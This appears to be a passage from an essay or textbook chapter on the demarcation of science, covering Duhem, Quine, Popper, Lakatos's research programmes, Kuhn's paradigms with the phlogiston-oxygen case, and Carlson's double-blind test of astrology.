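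The same difficulty arises if Popper's overloaded thread fails to break. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978) listed several possible explanations. A hidden magnet in the ceiling might be pulling on the iron weight, or the thread might be damp and damp threads might be stronger. Nobody can list every possible explanation, because the error may lie in something the experimenter never thought of as an assumption.

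Duhem meant his thesis for physics. According to Lakatos, Duhem agreed with the physiologist Claude Bernard that experiments alone can decide the fate of a theory in physiology. Gillies doubts that the thesis holds even for all of physics. He thinks that enough observed positions off an ellipse would refute Kepler's law of elliptical orbits without any auxiliary hypothesis. This exception is weaker than it looks, because astronomers on a moving Earth see only a planet's direction. They need assumptions about the Earth's orbit and about how air bends light before they have any positions to plot.

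The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a much wider claim in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. For Quine, a test involves everything we believe, including mathematics and logic. An astronomer who insisted that there are only seven planets could decide that everyone who had observed Uranus was hallucinating, or could revise a law of logic. Duhem made no such claim, though philosophers often speak of a "Duhem–Quine thesis". According to the commentary *The Duhem-Quine Thesis and Underdetermination*, the two arguments differ so much in scope that the joint name makes little historical sense. Both make the point that after a failed prediction, we may not know which belief to give up, which *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls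 "holist underdetermination".

Lakatos distinguished a weak and a strong reading of the Duhem-Quine thesis. On the weak reading, no experiment can refute a single hypothesis in isolation, and there are always many ways to make our beliefs consistent again after a failed prediction. Popper accepted this point of logic when he said that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory. On the strong reading, there is also no rational way to choose among the possible changes. That would defeat demarcation, since a creationist's evasions would then be as reasonable as Le Verrier's search for a planet. Laudan traces much of the later doubt about scientific method to arguments from underdetermination. But the strong reading does not follow from the weak one, because it is often unreasonable to keep a belief even when we can do so without contradicting ourselves.

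Lakatos mentions that Grünbaum, Popper's critic on Freud, used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to argue that we can sometimes be confident enough in the auxiliary hypotheses to blame the theory. The same reasoning can also lead us to blame the auxiliary hypotheses instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that astronomers think *T* is 95 per cent likely to be true and *A* 60 per cent, and that the two are independent. The failed prediction rules out the 57 per cent chance that both are true. Of the remaining 43 per cent, 38 is the chance that *T* is true and *A* false, and 3 is the chance that *A* is true and *T* false. If the failure was equally likely in all the remaining cases, the probability of *T* falls to 38/43, or about 88 per cent, and that of *A* to 3/43, or about 7 per cent.

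Astronomers in the 1840s had good reason to trust Newton's theory more than their list of planets. William Herschel had discovered Uranus only in 1781, and a faint, distant planet like Neptune could easily have escaped notice. Vulcan was less plausible, because a sizeable planet near the Sun ought to have been seen as a dark spot crossing the Sun's face or as a point of light during an eclipse. Astronomers could have recognised this difference in advance. Even so, proposing Vulcan was perhaps still more reasonable than giving up a theory as successful as Newton's.

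Duhem thought that scientists must rely on "good sense". His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who kept repairing the theory that light consists of particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Biot gave it up after Léon Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. He could logically have kept it by altering another auxiliary hypothesis, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem's account describes how experienced scientists often decide, but it gives nobody else a way to check their decisions. His own judgement was hardly reliable. He had warned that physicists might one day have to replace Newton's mechanics, yet in a wartime booklet of 1915 he dismissed relativity as a product of the German mind's disrespect for reality.

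### Popper's answer: an independent test

Popper wanted a rule that others could apply. He already required any new auxiliary hypothesis to make the whole system more falsifiable, and in the 1950s he added that it must be independently testable, meaning testable by something other than the failure it was meant to explain. Le Verrier's hypothesis about Uranus meets this requirement because he specified an orbit and a position where anyone with a good telescope could look. If he had said that Newton's laws hold for every planet except Uranus, or that Uranus was subject to a disturbance with no other effects, he would also have removed the contradiction. But the rescue would have been ad hoc, because it would have given astronomers nothing new to test.

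Popper's rule therefore excludes some rescues before anyone knows how they will turn out. It allows the Vulcan hypothesis, because astronomers could look for the planet, and they did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes from the two cases that falsificationism cannot explain why ad hoc hypotheses are sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. This is a little unfair to Popper, because neither hypothesis was ad hoc in the sense his rule forbids. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable, and the fact that it turned out to be a mistake does not show that it was unscientific from the beginning.

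The rule helps much less once the search has failed. Not finding Vulcan is evidence against Vulcan's existence, but a Newtonian can then propose something else. Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary story about a newly discovered planet that departs from its calculated path. A physicist suggests that a smaller planet is disturbing it, and astronomers build a larger telescope but see nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the smaller planet, and they send up a satellite, which detects no cloud. He next suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and they send up another satellite, which detects no field. All three suggestions are independently testable and fail, yet nobody in the story rejects Newton's theory. Either someone thinks of another auxiliary hypothesis or everyone forgets the matter.

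Popper had asked psychoanalysts what observation would convince them that their theory itself was wrong, and not just one version of it. Lakatos asked the same question about Newtonians, and suspected that some of them could not have answered it any better than the analysts. Popper later required that some of the independent tests of a new hypothesis succeed. This requirement counts against the physicist in Lakatos's story, but it does not specify how many failures are too many, or whether to reject the theory or only its latest repair.

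### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos admired Popper and set out to improve on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls the result a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos thought it a mistake to call a single theory scientific or unscientific. His criterion mainly differs from Popper's in that it judges a research programme, which is a series of theories that share a protected core.

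Imre Lakatos called the central claims of a research programme its "hard core". In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, researchers decide not to blame these laws and instead change something in the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the number of planets, their masses, or the way the atmosphere bends light. Popper's supreme rule was that scientists must not protect any statement from falsification. Lakatos replied that they protect their core statements all the time and are often right to do so, because if they abandoned a theory at the first difficulty, they would never find out how successful it could be.

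A programme also includes what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed Sun. But by his own third law the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he had both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then allowed for several planets, and later treated the Sun and planets as balls instead of points. No observation prompted these changes. Newton knew that his early models were false, so a mismatch between one of them and observations would have taught him little.

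Lakatos compared each version of a programme with the one before it to tell good changes from bad ones. A series of theories is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts some novel fact the previous one did not. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only now and then, because good ideas can take a long time to succeed. A programme is *degenerating* when its supporters change it only to accommodate facts already known or discovered by a rival programme.

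Lakatos used Marxism as his example of degeneration in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. When wages rose, they explained it by a theory of imperialism, and they later also explained the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. Popper had reached a similar verdict, but on the ground that Marxists would not accept refutations. Lakatos could not use that argument, because he thought Newtonians did not accept them either. He objected instead that the Marxists' after-the-fact explanations never led to the discovery of anything new.

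Lakatos also redefined falsification. On his account, a theory *T* is falsified only when someone has proposed another theory *T′* that predicts novel facts, explains everything that *T* successfully explained, and has had some of its new predictions confirmed. A test therefore compares at least two theories against the evidence, and a failed prediction does not falsify a theory until a better one appears.

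Le Verrier's two planets show how this works:

1. Newton's core together with seven planets gave the wrong path for Uranus. This was an anomaly, Kuhn's word for a result that conflicts with what a theory leads scientists to expect, and it did not yet refute anything in the core.
2. Adding an eighth planet was theoretically progressive as soon as Le Verrier published his calculations, because the new version implied that a planet would be visible where nobody had seen one. It became empirically progressive when the observers in Berlin found Neptune.
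3. Adding Vulcan was theoretically progressive too, for the same reason. No confirmation followed, so this step brought no empirical progress, though the programme still had its earlier successes.
4. General relativity implied that the Sun bends starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gives, and the eclipse observations of 1919 supported it. It also reproduced Newton's successful predictions to a very close approximation and gave the right figure for Mercury. It therefore met all three conditions for falsifying Newton's theory.

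On this account, Mercury's orbit did not refute Newton in Le Verrier's time. It was one of several unsolved problems, and it became a refutation only in hindsight, after Einstein explained it better. This fits how physicists behaved. But Lakatos's slogan is too strong for smaller hypotheses. Most astronomers had given up Vulcan before 1915 because they could not find it, even though they had no better explanation of Mercury's motion. A failed prediction can be enough to discredit a specific claim that we know how to check, but it is much less likely to discredit a theory that has succeeded in hundreds of other cases.

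### What makes a prediction novel?

So much depends on the word "novel" that Lakatos had to explain it more than once. At first he meant a fact that nobody expected, or that rival theories ruled out. One of his favourite examples was the comet that Edmond Halley saw in 1682 and expected, on Newtonian principles, to return. It reappeared in 1758, after both Halley and Newton had died. (Lakatos claimed that Halley had calculated the time to the minute. In fact he gave only a rough date.)

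By this definition, Mercury's orbit could not count as a novel success for Einstein, since astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years. Yet physicists regarded it as some of the best evidence for his theory. Lakatos therefore adopted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, who held that a known fact can be novel for a theory if it played no part in the theory's design. The amendment also helps Copernicus, whose programme had no novel success under the original definition until astronomers observed the phases of Venus by telescope, more than sixty years after his book appeared. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards against the stars. They had to adjust extra circles in Ptolemy's Earth-centred system to reproduce this, whereas it follows from the basic arrangement of Copernicus's system, because the Earth and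 the other planets overtake one another as they circle the Sun.

Lakatos and Zahar said that Mercury played no role in Einstein's original design. This is doubtful, because Einstein wrote in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravitation. It is more defensible to say that he did not adjust the theory to fit the figure of 43 arcseconds, since general relativity has no adjustable constant that he could have set to produce it. The amendment improves the criterion, because a theory deserves little credit for fitting facts its author used to construct it. But it also makes the criterion harder for outsiders to apply, because they need to know how the author arrived at the theory.

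Even a successful novel prediction does not always show scientific progress. Suppose a Newtonian adds to the law of gravitation the unrelated guess that a certain lake contains an unknown species of fish, and someone then catches one. The enlarged theory has predicted a novel fact, but physics has made no progress. Ayer's criterion of meaning had a similar weakness. Lakatos answered that a new hypothesis must fit the programme's positive heuristic. The hypothesis of Neptune's existence does, because Newtonians explain a planet's motion by the pull of other bodies, but the guess about the fish does not. How close the fit must be is a matter of judgement, and Lakatos admitted that he needed something like Duhem's appeal to simplicity here.

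### How long may a programme degenerate?

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all the elements are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. But chemists kept measuring the weight of chlorine as about 35.5. Prout's supporters could say that the samples were impure, but better purification did not change the result. In the twentieth century physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which ordinary chemical purification does not separate. The measurements had been accurate, but chemists had wrongly assumed that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom. Anyone who had rejected Prout's idea after fifty years of bad results would have rejected an idea that was nearly right.

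Lakatos concluded that a degenerating programme may always recover, and that it is not dishonest to keep working on one. He set no time limit. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that without one, Lakatos's standards were merely "verbal ornaments". What looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer period of progress, so someone who wants to keep a theory can always ask for more time. An astronomer in 1900 could have said that Vulcan would turn up at the next eclipse, and a creationist can say that the evidence will come. If Lakatos must allow both, his criterion seems to rule nothing out. Kuhn likewise demanded criteria that scientists could use at the time.

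Lakatos answered that his critics had confused appraising a research programme with advising people what to do. He claimed only to judge how well a programme had done so far. People may reasonably work on one with a poor record, just as they may reasonably take a gamble, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." He said they must keep a public record of its successes and failures and admit when a rival is ahead.

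This reply is better than it may seem, because it forbids misreporting a programme's record. An astronomer in 1900 may keep looking for Vulcan, provided he admits that all the earlier searches failed. A creationist who tells a school board that creation science has as good a record as evolutionary biology is misreporting that record, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by pseudoscience. Lakatos blurred the point in his radio talk by treating "degenerating" and "pseudoscientific" as equivalent. If they were, a programme could become pseudoscience through bad luck alone, even if its supporters reported every failure honestly.

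Lakatos was less convincing when he gave advice after all. He wrote that editors should refuse to publish papers from degenerating programmes, which would mostly repeat old positions or explain away contrary evidence, and that foundations should refuse to fund the work. Editors and foundations have to decide at a particular time, so Feyerabend's question applies to them. If they had followed this policy strictly with Prout's supporters, they might have ended a programme that was going to recover. They would also need some reason to think that a programme with a good record will continue to do well, which is what Salmon's engineer had asked Popper for. Lakatos conceded that his standards give no such reason unless we add an inductive principle connecting success by those standards with truth.

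Lakatos said that editors and foundations would have to use common sense to decide when a research programme has had enough time, guided by its record of progress and degeneration. He had criticised Duhem for leaving too much to good sense. He gave his own judges clearer instructions about what to look for, but still left the timing to them.

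## What did Kuhn put in the place of falsification?

Duhem and Lakatos both left some decisions to the judgement of experienced scientists. Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science, wanted to know how scientists acquire that judgement. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that they spend most of their careers working within a theory they take for granted and question it only in rare periods of upheaval. He thought Popper had described these upheavals and mistaken them for the whole of science.

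### From phlogiston to oxygen

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought every combustible material contained and gave off as it burned. On this view, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl, who gave the theory its standard form, extended it to metals. Many metals turn to powder when heated in air, and chemists called this powder a calx (now called an oxide). Stahl thought a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston, and that heating drove the phlogiston out. Heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal. On this theory, charcoal must be rich in phlogiston because it leaves hardly any ash when it burns, and it passes some of that phlogiston to the calx.

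Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm, but he used the word loosely. The British philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-one senses of it in his book. Her paper appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), which grew out of a debate in London between Kuhn and Popper's circle. Kuhn agreed that he had been confusing and later separated two main senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its laws, instruments and standards. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem that students learn to imitate. For example, a chemist who has understood how charcoal restores a metal can treat an unfamiliar reaction as another transfer of phlogiston, even without a rule for recognising one.

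Kuhn compared this to learning what a swan is. Someone who has seen ten swans, along with some ducks and geese, can usually recognise the next swan without a definition. If she then meets a black bird that otherwise looks like a swan, she has to decide whether it refutes "All swans are white" or belongs to a new species. Logic would force the decision only if she had a complete definition of "swan", and Kuhn thought that scientists seldom have such definitions. Popper could reply that he had always said scientists accept basic statements by decision. But his criterion supposes that scientists can work out from a theory which observations would contradict it, and Kuhn thought they can do this clearly only for the cases they already expect.

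Kuhn called research within a paradigm normal science. Scientists doing it seek few surprises. In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn remarked that someone measuring a wavelength may know everything about the result in advance except its finest detail. Chemists who accepted phlogiston worked out which substances were rich in it and used it to classify the "airs", or gases, that they were learning to collect.

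Metals become heavier when they turn to calx, which did not fit the theory that they lose phlogiston in the process. Chemists had known of such cases since the seventeenth century without worrying much about them, but in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that the gain was general among the metals he tested. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, and others that particles of fire enter the metal as the phlogiston leaves. When specialists cannot resolve an anomaly like this despite their best efforts, some may lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. A typical sign is that people start to defend several incompatible versions of what had been one theory, as happened with phlogiston.

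In August 1774 the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour. He concluded that it was air containing very little phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a lot of it, and named it "dephlogisticated air". The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele had made the same gas earlier but published later. In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier already suspected that burning substances take something from the air. He heated mercury for twelve days in contact with about 50 cubic inches of air, and about 8 cubic inches of the air disappeared while red calx formed on the mercury. When he heated the calx more strongly, it turned back into mercury and released about as much gas as the air had lost. It was the same gas Priestley had collected, but Lavoisier took this to be a component of ordinary air that combines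 with metals and so makes them heavier, and he called it oxygen.

This did not settle the matter, because the older theory still had successes that Lavoisier could not match. Metals give off a light, inflammable gas when they dissolve in acid, but calxes do not. If a metal is calx plus phlogiston, the gas may be the escaping phlogiston. Priestley reasoned that the gas should then turn a calx back into metal. He heated a calx of lead in it, the gas disappeared, and he got lead. Lavoisier had no good answer until 1783, when he learned that the inflammable gas, hydrogen, forms water when it burns. He could then say that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to form water, which Priestley had overlooked.

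Over the next decade or so, most chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory. Kuhn called such a change a scientific revolution because the community replaced its basic commitments instead of adding to them. He considered Lavoisier's discovery of oxygen revolutionary because chemists could not accept it without also accepting a new account of burning and of acids. When chemists found neon over a century later, they did not have to give up any basic commitments, because they already knew another inert gas, helium, and had a column for it in the periodic table. Kuhn also stressed that a change can be revolutionary for some groups and not for others, as oxygen was for chemists but not for most mathematical astronomers of the 1780s, who saw it as just another gas.

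The episode fits Popper's account poorly. The gain in weight contradicted the simplest form of the phlogiston theory for decades, and no single experiment made chemists give it up. Lakatos could describe it more easily, as the defeat of one programme by a more progressive one. But Lavoisier's theory did not explain why metals are so much more alike than their ores, which the old theory had explained by holding that all metals contain phlogiston. Kuhn had the impression that scientists rarely accept a new theory unless it solves nearly all the numerical puzzles its predecessor solved, but that they will sometimes sacrifice other explanations. If so, Lakatos's requirement that the new theory explain everything the old one successfully explained is too strict.

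### What incommensurability claims

Kuhn said that the theories on either side of a revolution are incommensurable. He borrowed the word from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare their lengths and see that the diagonal is longer.

Priestley and Lavoisier lacked a common measure in a similar sense. Priestley thought a metal was a compound and its calx a simpler substance, and Lavoisier thought the reverse. "Dephlogisticated air" means air without phlogiston, which describes all air if phlogiston does not exist, so the term does not simply mean "oxygen". The two men also disagreed about what a theory of chemistry most needed to explain. Lavoisier cared more about weights, and the followers of Stahl cared more about the qualities of substances, such as the shininess of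 metals. Each side could therefore count different things as successes.

Popper called the idea that people cannot rationally discuss their basic assumptions the "Myth of the Framework". He pointed out that many speakers of Chinese and Hopi have learned English very well, and said that the myth "exaggerates a difficulty into an impossibility". This is a good objection to the view that rival scientists cannot understand each other, but Kuhn denied holding that view. In his replies in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he said that communication across a revolution is partial and that patient people can improve it. Priestley and Lavoisier could watch the same candle flare up and weigh the same powder, but they lacked a neutral vocabulary in which to state everything that both theories implied and then count the errors. This claim is more modest than the one many readers found in Kuhn's book, where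 he had compared a change of paradigm to a conversion.

### Puzzle-solving as the mark of a science

Kuhn first set out his views on demarcation in "Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?", the paper he gave at the London debate. He said that scientists constantly test things, but usually they are testing their own guesses about how to solve a problem. A chemist may guess that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth. If the test is negative, her colleagues will conclude that she guessed wrong, not that chemistry is wrong. Kuhn called such problems puzzles because, as in chess, the rules are not in question and a failure counts against the player.

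Kuhn then reversed Popper's account of the origins of science, which traced science to the critical debates of the early Greek philosophers. He argued that endless debate about fundamentals is typical of philosophy and much of social science. Astronomy and the mathematical parts of optics, he said, became sciences when their practitioners stopped debating fundamentals and began to solve puzzles. He held that a field becomes a science when it can support a tradition of puzzle-solving, in which practitioners agree on what counts as a solution and can learn from a failure what to try next.

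Kuhn warned that "we must not, I think, seek a sharp or decisive" criterion. He had considered a stricter one, which required a science's conclusions to follow logically from premises its practitioners share. But this would count surveying and navigation as sciences and exclude taxonomy, historical geology and the theory of evolution.

Popper conceded that he had been only dimly aware of normal science. But he thought that the normal scientist was "a person one ought to be sorry for", a victim of bad teaching, and that the spread of this attitude endangered science and even civilisation. Kuhn answered that people who take a theory for granted can apply it in far greater detail than people who are always attacking it, and so find out exactly where it fails. His best example was quantum theory. From 1913 physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom, although they knew that it contradicted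 other parts of physics. They made discoveries with it at an extraordinary rate until about 1922, when they met three problems they could not solve, which concerned the helium atom, the behaviour of atoms in magnetic fields, and the behaviour of light. Work on the last two led within three years to a new quantum mechanics.

Whether most science is normal science in Kuhn's sense is harder to establish. Feyerabend pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists used three incompatible approaches at once, based on mechanics, heat and electromagnetic fields, and Popper made a similar point about theories of matter since antiquity. Kuhn replied that the relevant communities are much smaller than "physicists", often a hundred people or fewer, and that such a group can agree on its own puzzles while others think differently. The historian L. Pearce Williams raised a more awkward doubt. Michael Faraday's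 published papers on electricity from the 1830s look like a model of puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821. If Faraday was doing revolutionary science in private, other scientists may have been too. Kuhn granted that historians had studied too few cases closely.

### Astrology

Popper and Kuhn agreed that astrology is not a science, but for different reasons. Popper said that astrologers escape refutation by making their prophecies vague. Kuhn replied that in the centuries when educated people respected astrology, astrologers made many definite predictions that failed, and admitted it. They attributed these failures to the extreme complexity of forecasting for an individual, errors in tables of planetary positions, and the fact that few people know exactly when they were born. Doctors and weather forecasters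 excuse their failures in much the same way, so Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in the excuses themselves.

Kuhn argued that astrologers had no way to act on a failed prediction. When a planet was not where an astronomer had predicted, he could check old observations, make new ones or adjust the circles in his model, and each of these tasks gave him puzzles to solve. When an astrologer's forecast failed, there were too many possible causes, most of them beyond his knowledge or control, and he could not tell from the failure which to correct. Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler practised both subjects, but only their astronomy improved in this way. Kuhn classed astrology as a craft, similar to the medicine of earlier centuries, with rules of practice but no research. In his view, this would have kept astrology from becoming a science even if the stars had governed people's lives.

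This consequence is reasonable if we distinguish being right from being able to find out, though it seems strange at first. It also puts Kuhn at odds with the historian Michael Gordin, who, as Bárdos and Tuboly report, classes astrology among the "vestigial sciences", which people once counted as science and later rejected. Gordin classifies astrology by what people called it at the time, whereas Kuhn judged it by what its practitioners could do.

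The philosopher Paul Thagard wanted to explain why astrology is a pseudoscience and not merely a craft. In 1978 he proposed two conditions that a theory or discipline claiming to be scientific must meet to count as a pseudoscience. *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* summarises them. First, the theory or discipline has long been less progressive than its competitors and faces many more unsolved problems. Second, its practitioners make little attempt to solve these problems, do not compare their theory with others, and are selective about the evidence they consider. The second condition separates Thagard from Lakatos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience, Lakatos would condemn a discipline that fails to progress even if its members are working hard to improve it, but Thagard would not.

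Thagard's criterion depends on what alternatives are available. He concluded that astrology became a pseudoscience only in the nineteenth century, when modern psychology began to offer rival explanations of personality. This is compatible with Kuhn's view that astrology was never a science, because under Thagard's criterion a craft that makes no progress becomes a pseudoscience only when its practitioners ignore a better alternative. A weakness of the criterion is that it judges a whole community by what its members typically do, even though some astrologers have been willing to test their theory.

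### Carlson's experiment

The best-known test of this kind grew out of complaints by scientists that the experiments favouring astrology were badly run, and by astrologers that the unfavourable ones tested a caricature of astrology. The physicist Shawn Carlson designed the experiment with scientists and astrologers and described it in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), and *Nature* published it in 1985. Advisers from the National Council for Geocosmic Research, an astrological organisation, helped choose what to test. They also listed about 90 respected astrologers with some background in psychology, 28 of whom agreed to take part.

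Each astrologer received natal charts, which show the positions of the planets at a person's birth. Each chart came with three profiles from the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 480 true-or-false questions that scores people on 18 traits. One profile belonged to the chart's subject, and Carlson had drawn the other two at random. The astrologers had to choose the profile that best fitted the chart. Code numbers hid everyone's identity from both the astrologers and Carlson, and the volunteers had to document their times of birth. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the advising astrologers predicted a success rate of at least half.

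The astrologers chose correctly for 40 of the 116 charts, or 34 per cent. Guessing would have given about 39 correct choices, and the success rate the astrologers predicted, one half, would have given 58. The result was 3.3 standard deviations below their prediction, and Carlson had decided beforehand that 2.5 would be enough to reject it. If the astrologers could succeed half the time, they would do this badly in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. They were also no more likely to be right when they rated the fit between chart and profile highly.

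In another part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick out the astrologer's description of themselves from three. They succeeded 28 times out of 83, again about a third. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because the volunteers had not reliably recognised their own questionnaire profiles either. Perhaps people are bad at recognising descriptions of themselves. *Science versus the stars (2008)* later made that explanation less plausible. In that experiment, 52 students had to choose between one real and one false summary. They recognised their own results on a different personality test more often than chance would predict, but not their own astrological summaries.

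Carlson's conclusion that his experiment "clearly refutes the astrological hypothesis" is right about the hypothesis his advisers had agreed to, but too strong if it means that the charts contain no information at all. If the astrologers' true success rate were 40 per cent, they would still get 40 or fewer right out of 116 about one time in eight. They also ranked the correct profile last only 28 times, compared with the 38 expected from guessing. A defender of astrology could reasonably ask for a larger experiment, but could not reasonably maintain that astrologers are right half the time.

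The experiment counts against Popper's diagnosis. A description of someone's character may be vague, but it becomes a claim that can fail when astrologers have to choose one profile out of three. The experiment fits Kuhn's diagnosis better, because the astrologers could not tell from the result what to correct. They might have given a planet the wrong meaning, used the wrong division of the sky or misread the questionnaire.

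### Astrologers, safebreakers and sociologists

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Popper raised two objections to Kuhn's proposal in 1974. He said that astrologers do solve puzzles, so Kuhn would have to accept astrology as a science. He also called it a "major disaster" to replace a rational criterion with a sociological one.

The first objection is correct if a puzzle is any minor problem that leaves the routine unaffected, as Popper defined it. Calculating a natal chart by hand is a puzzle in this sense. Kepler is an even better example for Popper, since he kept weather records for years to find out which angles between planets affect the weather, and hoped to use the results to reform astrology. Kuhn needs to say that a puzzle counts only if people can use their failures to improve the theory or its predictions, and that Kepler's attempt did not start a tradition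 in which others could do this.

Feyerabend had already made a related objection. He argued that if solving puzzles makes an activity a science, then organised crime is a science. A professional safebreaker takes the known types of safe for granted and works on the peculiarities of the one in front of him, and if he fails, his colleagues blame him and not the theory of electromagnetism. Organised crime even has innovators, such as the American bank robber John Dillinger, who rehearsed in life-size models of the banks he meant to rob. Criminals know that they want money, but Feyerabend thought Kuhn had gone wrong by not discussing the aim of science.

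Kuhn's reply, which he published beside Feyerabend's essay, was that he was only concerned with fields that try to explain some range of natural phenomena in detail. Among these, a field becomes a mature science when it meets four conditions:

1. Its practice yields concrete predictions about nature, as Popper required.
2. For some interesting class of phenomena, the predictions succeed consistently.
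3. The methods of prediction rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them.
4. Improving them is difficult enough to demand great talent and devotion.

Safebreakers are now excluded because they are not trying to explain nature. Astrology fails the second condition because, apart from the tides and the average length of the menstrual cycle, astrologers could not say in advance which of their predictions would succeed. It also fails the third, and this answers most of Popper's later objection about puzzles. But Kuhn made a large concession to get this result, since puzzle-solving no longer identifies a science by itself. A science must also have a stated aim, predictive success and testability, which Kuhn now accepted as a necessary condition. The third condition is the most valuable part of the proposal because it explains what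 was wrong with astrology better than falsifiability does, and an outsider can investigate it by asking practitioners what they changed after their last failure.

The charge that Kuhn's criterion is sociological is true, and he did not deny it. In 1970 Popper asked whether we should consult normal or extraordinary sociologists about the nature of science, and called sociology "riddled with fashions". Kuhn answered that he used no sociological theories, only observations of how scientists behave, which Popper used too. He added that Popper's rules were instructions for a community, which is fair, at least for the rule that scientists must accept refutations.

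Another worry is that other fields might take Kuhn's description as a recipe. Feyerabend had met social scientists who believed that they could turn their subject into a science by agreeing on a single theory and discouraging criticism. Kuhn said that they had misunderstood him. He intended his account to guide mature sciences as well as describe them, but he thought that no rule of method could make a field mature. He thought that philosophy, the arts and what he called proto-sciences, including many of the social sciences, should instead practise the constant criticism that Popper advocated.

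### Five values for choosing a theory

If scientists in a crisis cannot prove which theory is better, their choice may seem arbitrary. Lakatos said that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of mob psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that many philosophers thought being rational meant following rules, so when Kuhn denied that rules settle such choices, they thought he was calling science irrational. Kuhn had given this reading some support by writing that the historian will never find a point at which resistance to a new paradigm "becomes illogical or unscientific".

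Kuhn answered most fully in a 1973 lecture, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice". He listed five characteristics of a good theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with observations and experiments.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope:** it explains more than the facts it was designed for.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
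- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena or new relations between known ones.

Most of Kuhn's critics could have written this list. His own contribution was to call the five characteristics values instead of rules. People who share a value may apply it differently, and the values can conflict. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed fewer separate assumptions to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but calculating where a planet would be took no less work. His system was also inconsistent with the physics of the time, which explained why stones fall by placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. Even accuracy did not at first decide between Lavoisier's oxygen theory and Stahl's phlogiston theory, since Lavoisier's agreed better with the measured weights and Stahl's with the qualities that metals have in common.

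Kuhn considered this disagreement an advantage. Most theories that seem to be in trouble recover, so if every scientist abandoned a theory at the first serious anomaly, nobody would be left to show that the theory could account for it. But if nobody took the risk of working on an alternative, there would be no revolutions. When members of a community weigh the same values differently, some will keep working on the old theory while others try alternatives. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan defended phlogiston in a book in 1787 and gave it up in 1791, while Priestley, who knew the same experiments, was still defending it in print in 1800.

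The five values answer the charge that paradigm changes are irrational. Lavoisier's supporters had good reasons, which they could state and which their opponents recognised as reasons. A choice can be reasonable without being compulsory, as when two competent doctors recommend different treatments for the same patient. The values do not show that the community's eventual choice is closer to the truth, and Kuhn did not think we could recognise progress towards the truth. He claimed only that later theories solve more puzzles and solve them more precisely. Popper, who believed in objective truth, regarded this as relativism, a label Kuhn rejected. Like Popper and Lakatos, Kuhn left Hume's problem of induction unsolved.

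Kuhn's criterion also leaves it unclear whether people who hold out against a new theory are still scientists. Kuhn suggested that someone who keeps resisting after the whole profession has changed its mind may have ceased to be a scientist. By 1800 Priestley was nearly in that position, yet he was still doing experiments, publishing them and answering his critics. By Kuhn's own account of puzzle-solving, he was doing science, even though almost all other chemists had rejected the theory he was defending.

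## Is there a scientific method, and do scientists follow it?

According to Kuhn, scientists share values but weigh them differently, so two scientists can reasonably disagree about the same evidence. School textbooks often instead present the scientific method as a series of steps: observe something, propose a hypothesis, deduce a prediction, test it, and keep or revise the hypothesis. A common compromise is that the method is a set of rules in principle, but what scientists do in practice depends on circumstances the rules leave out.

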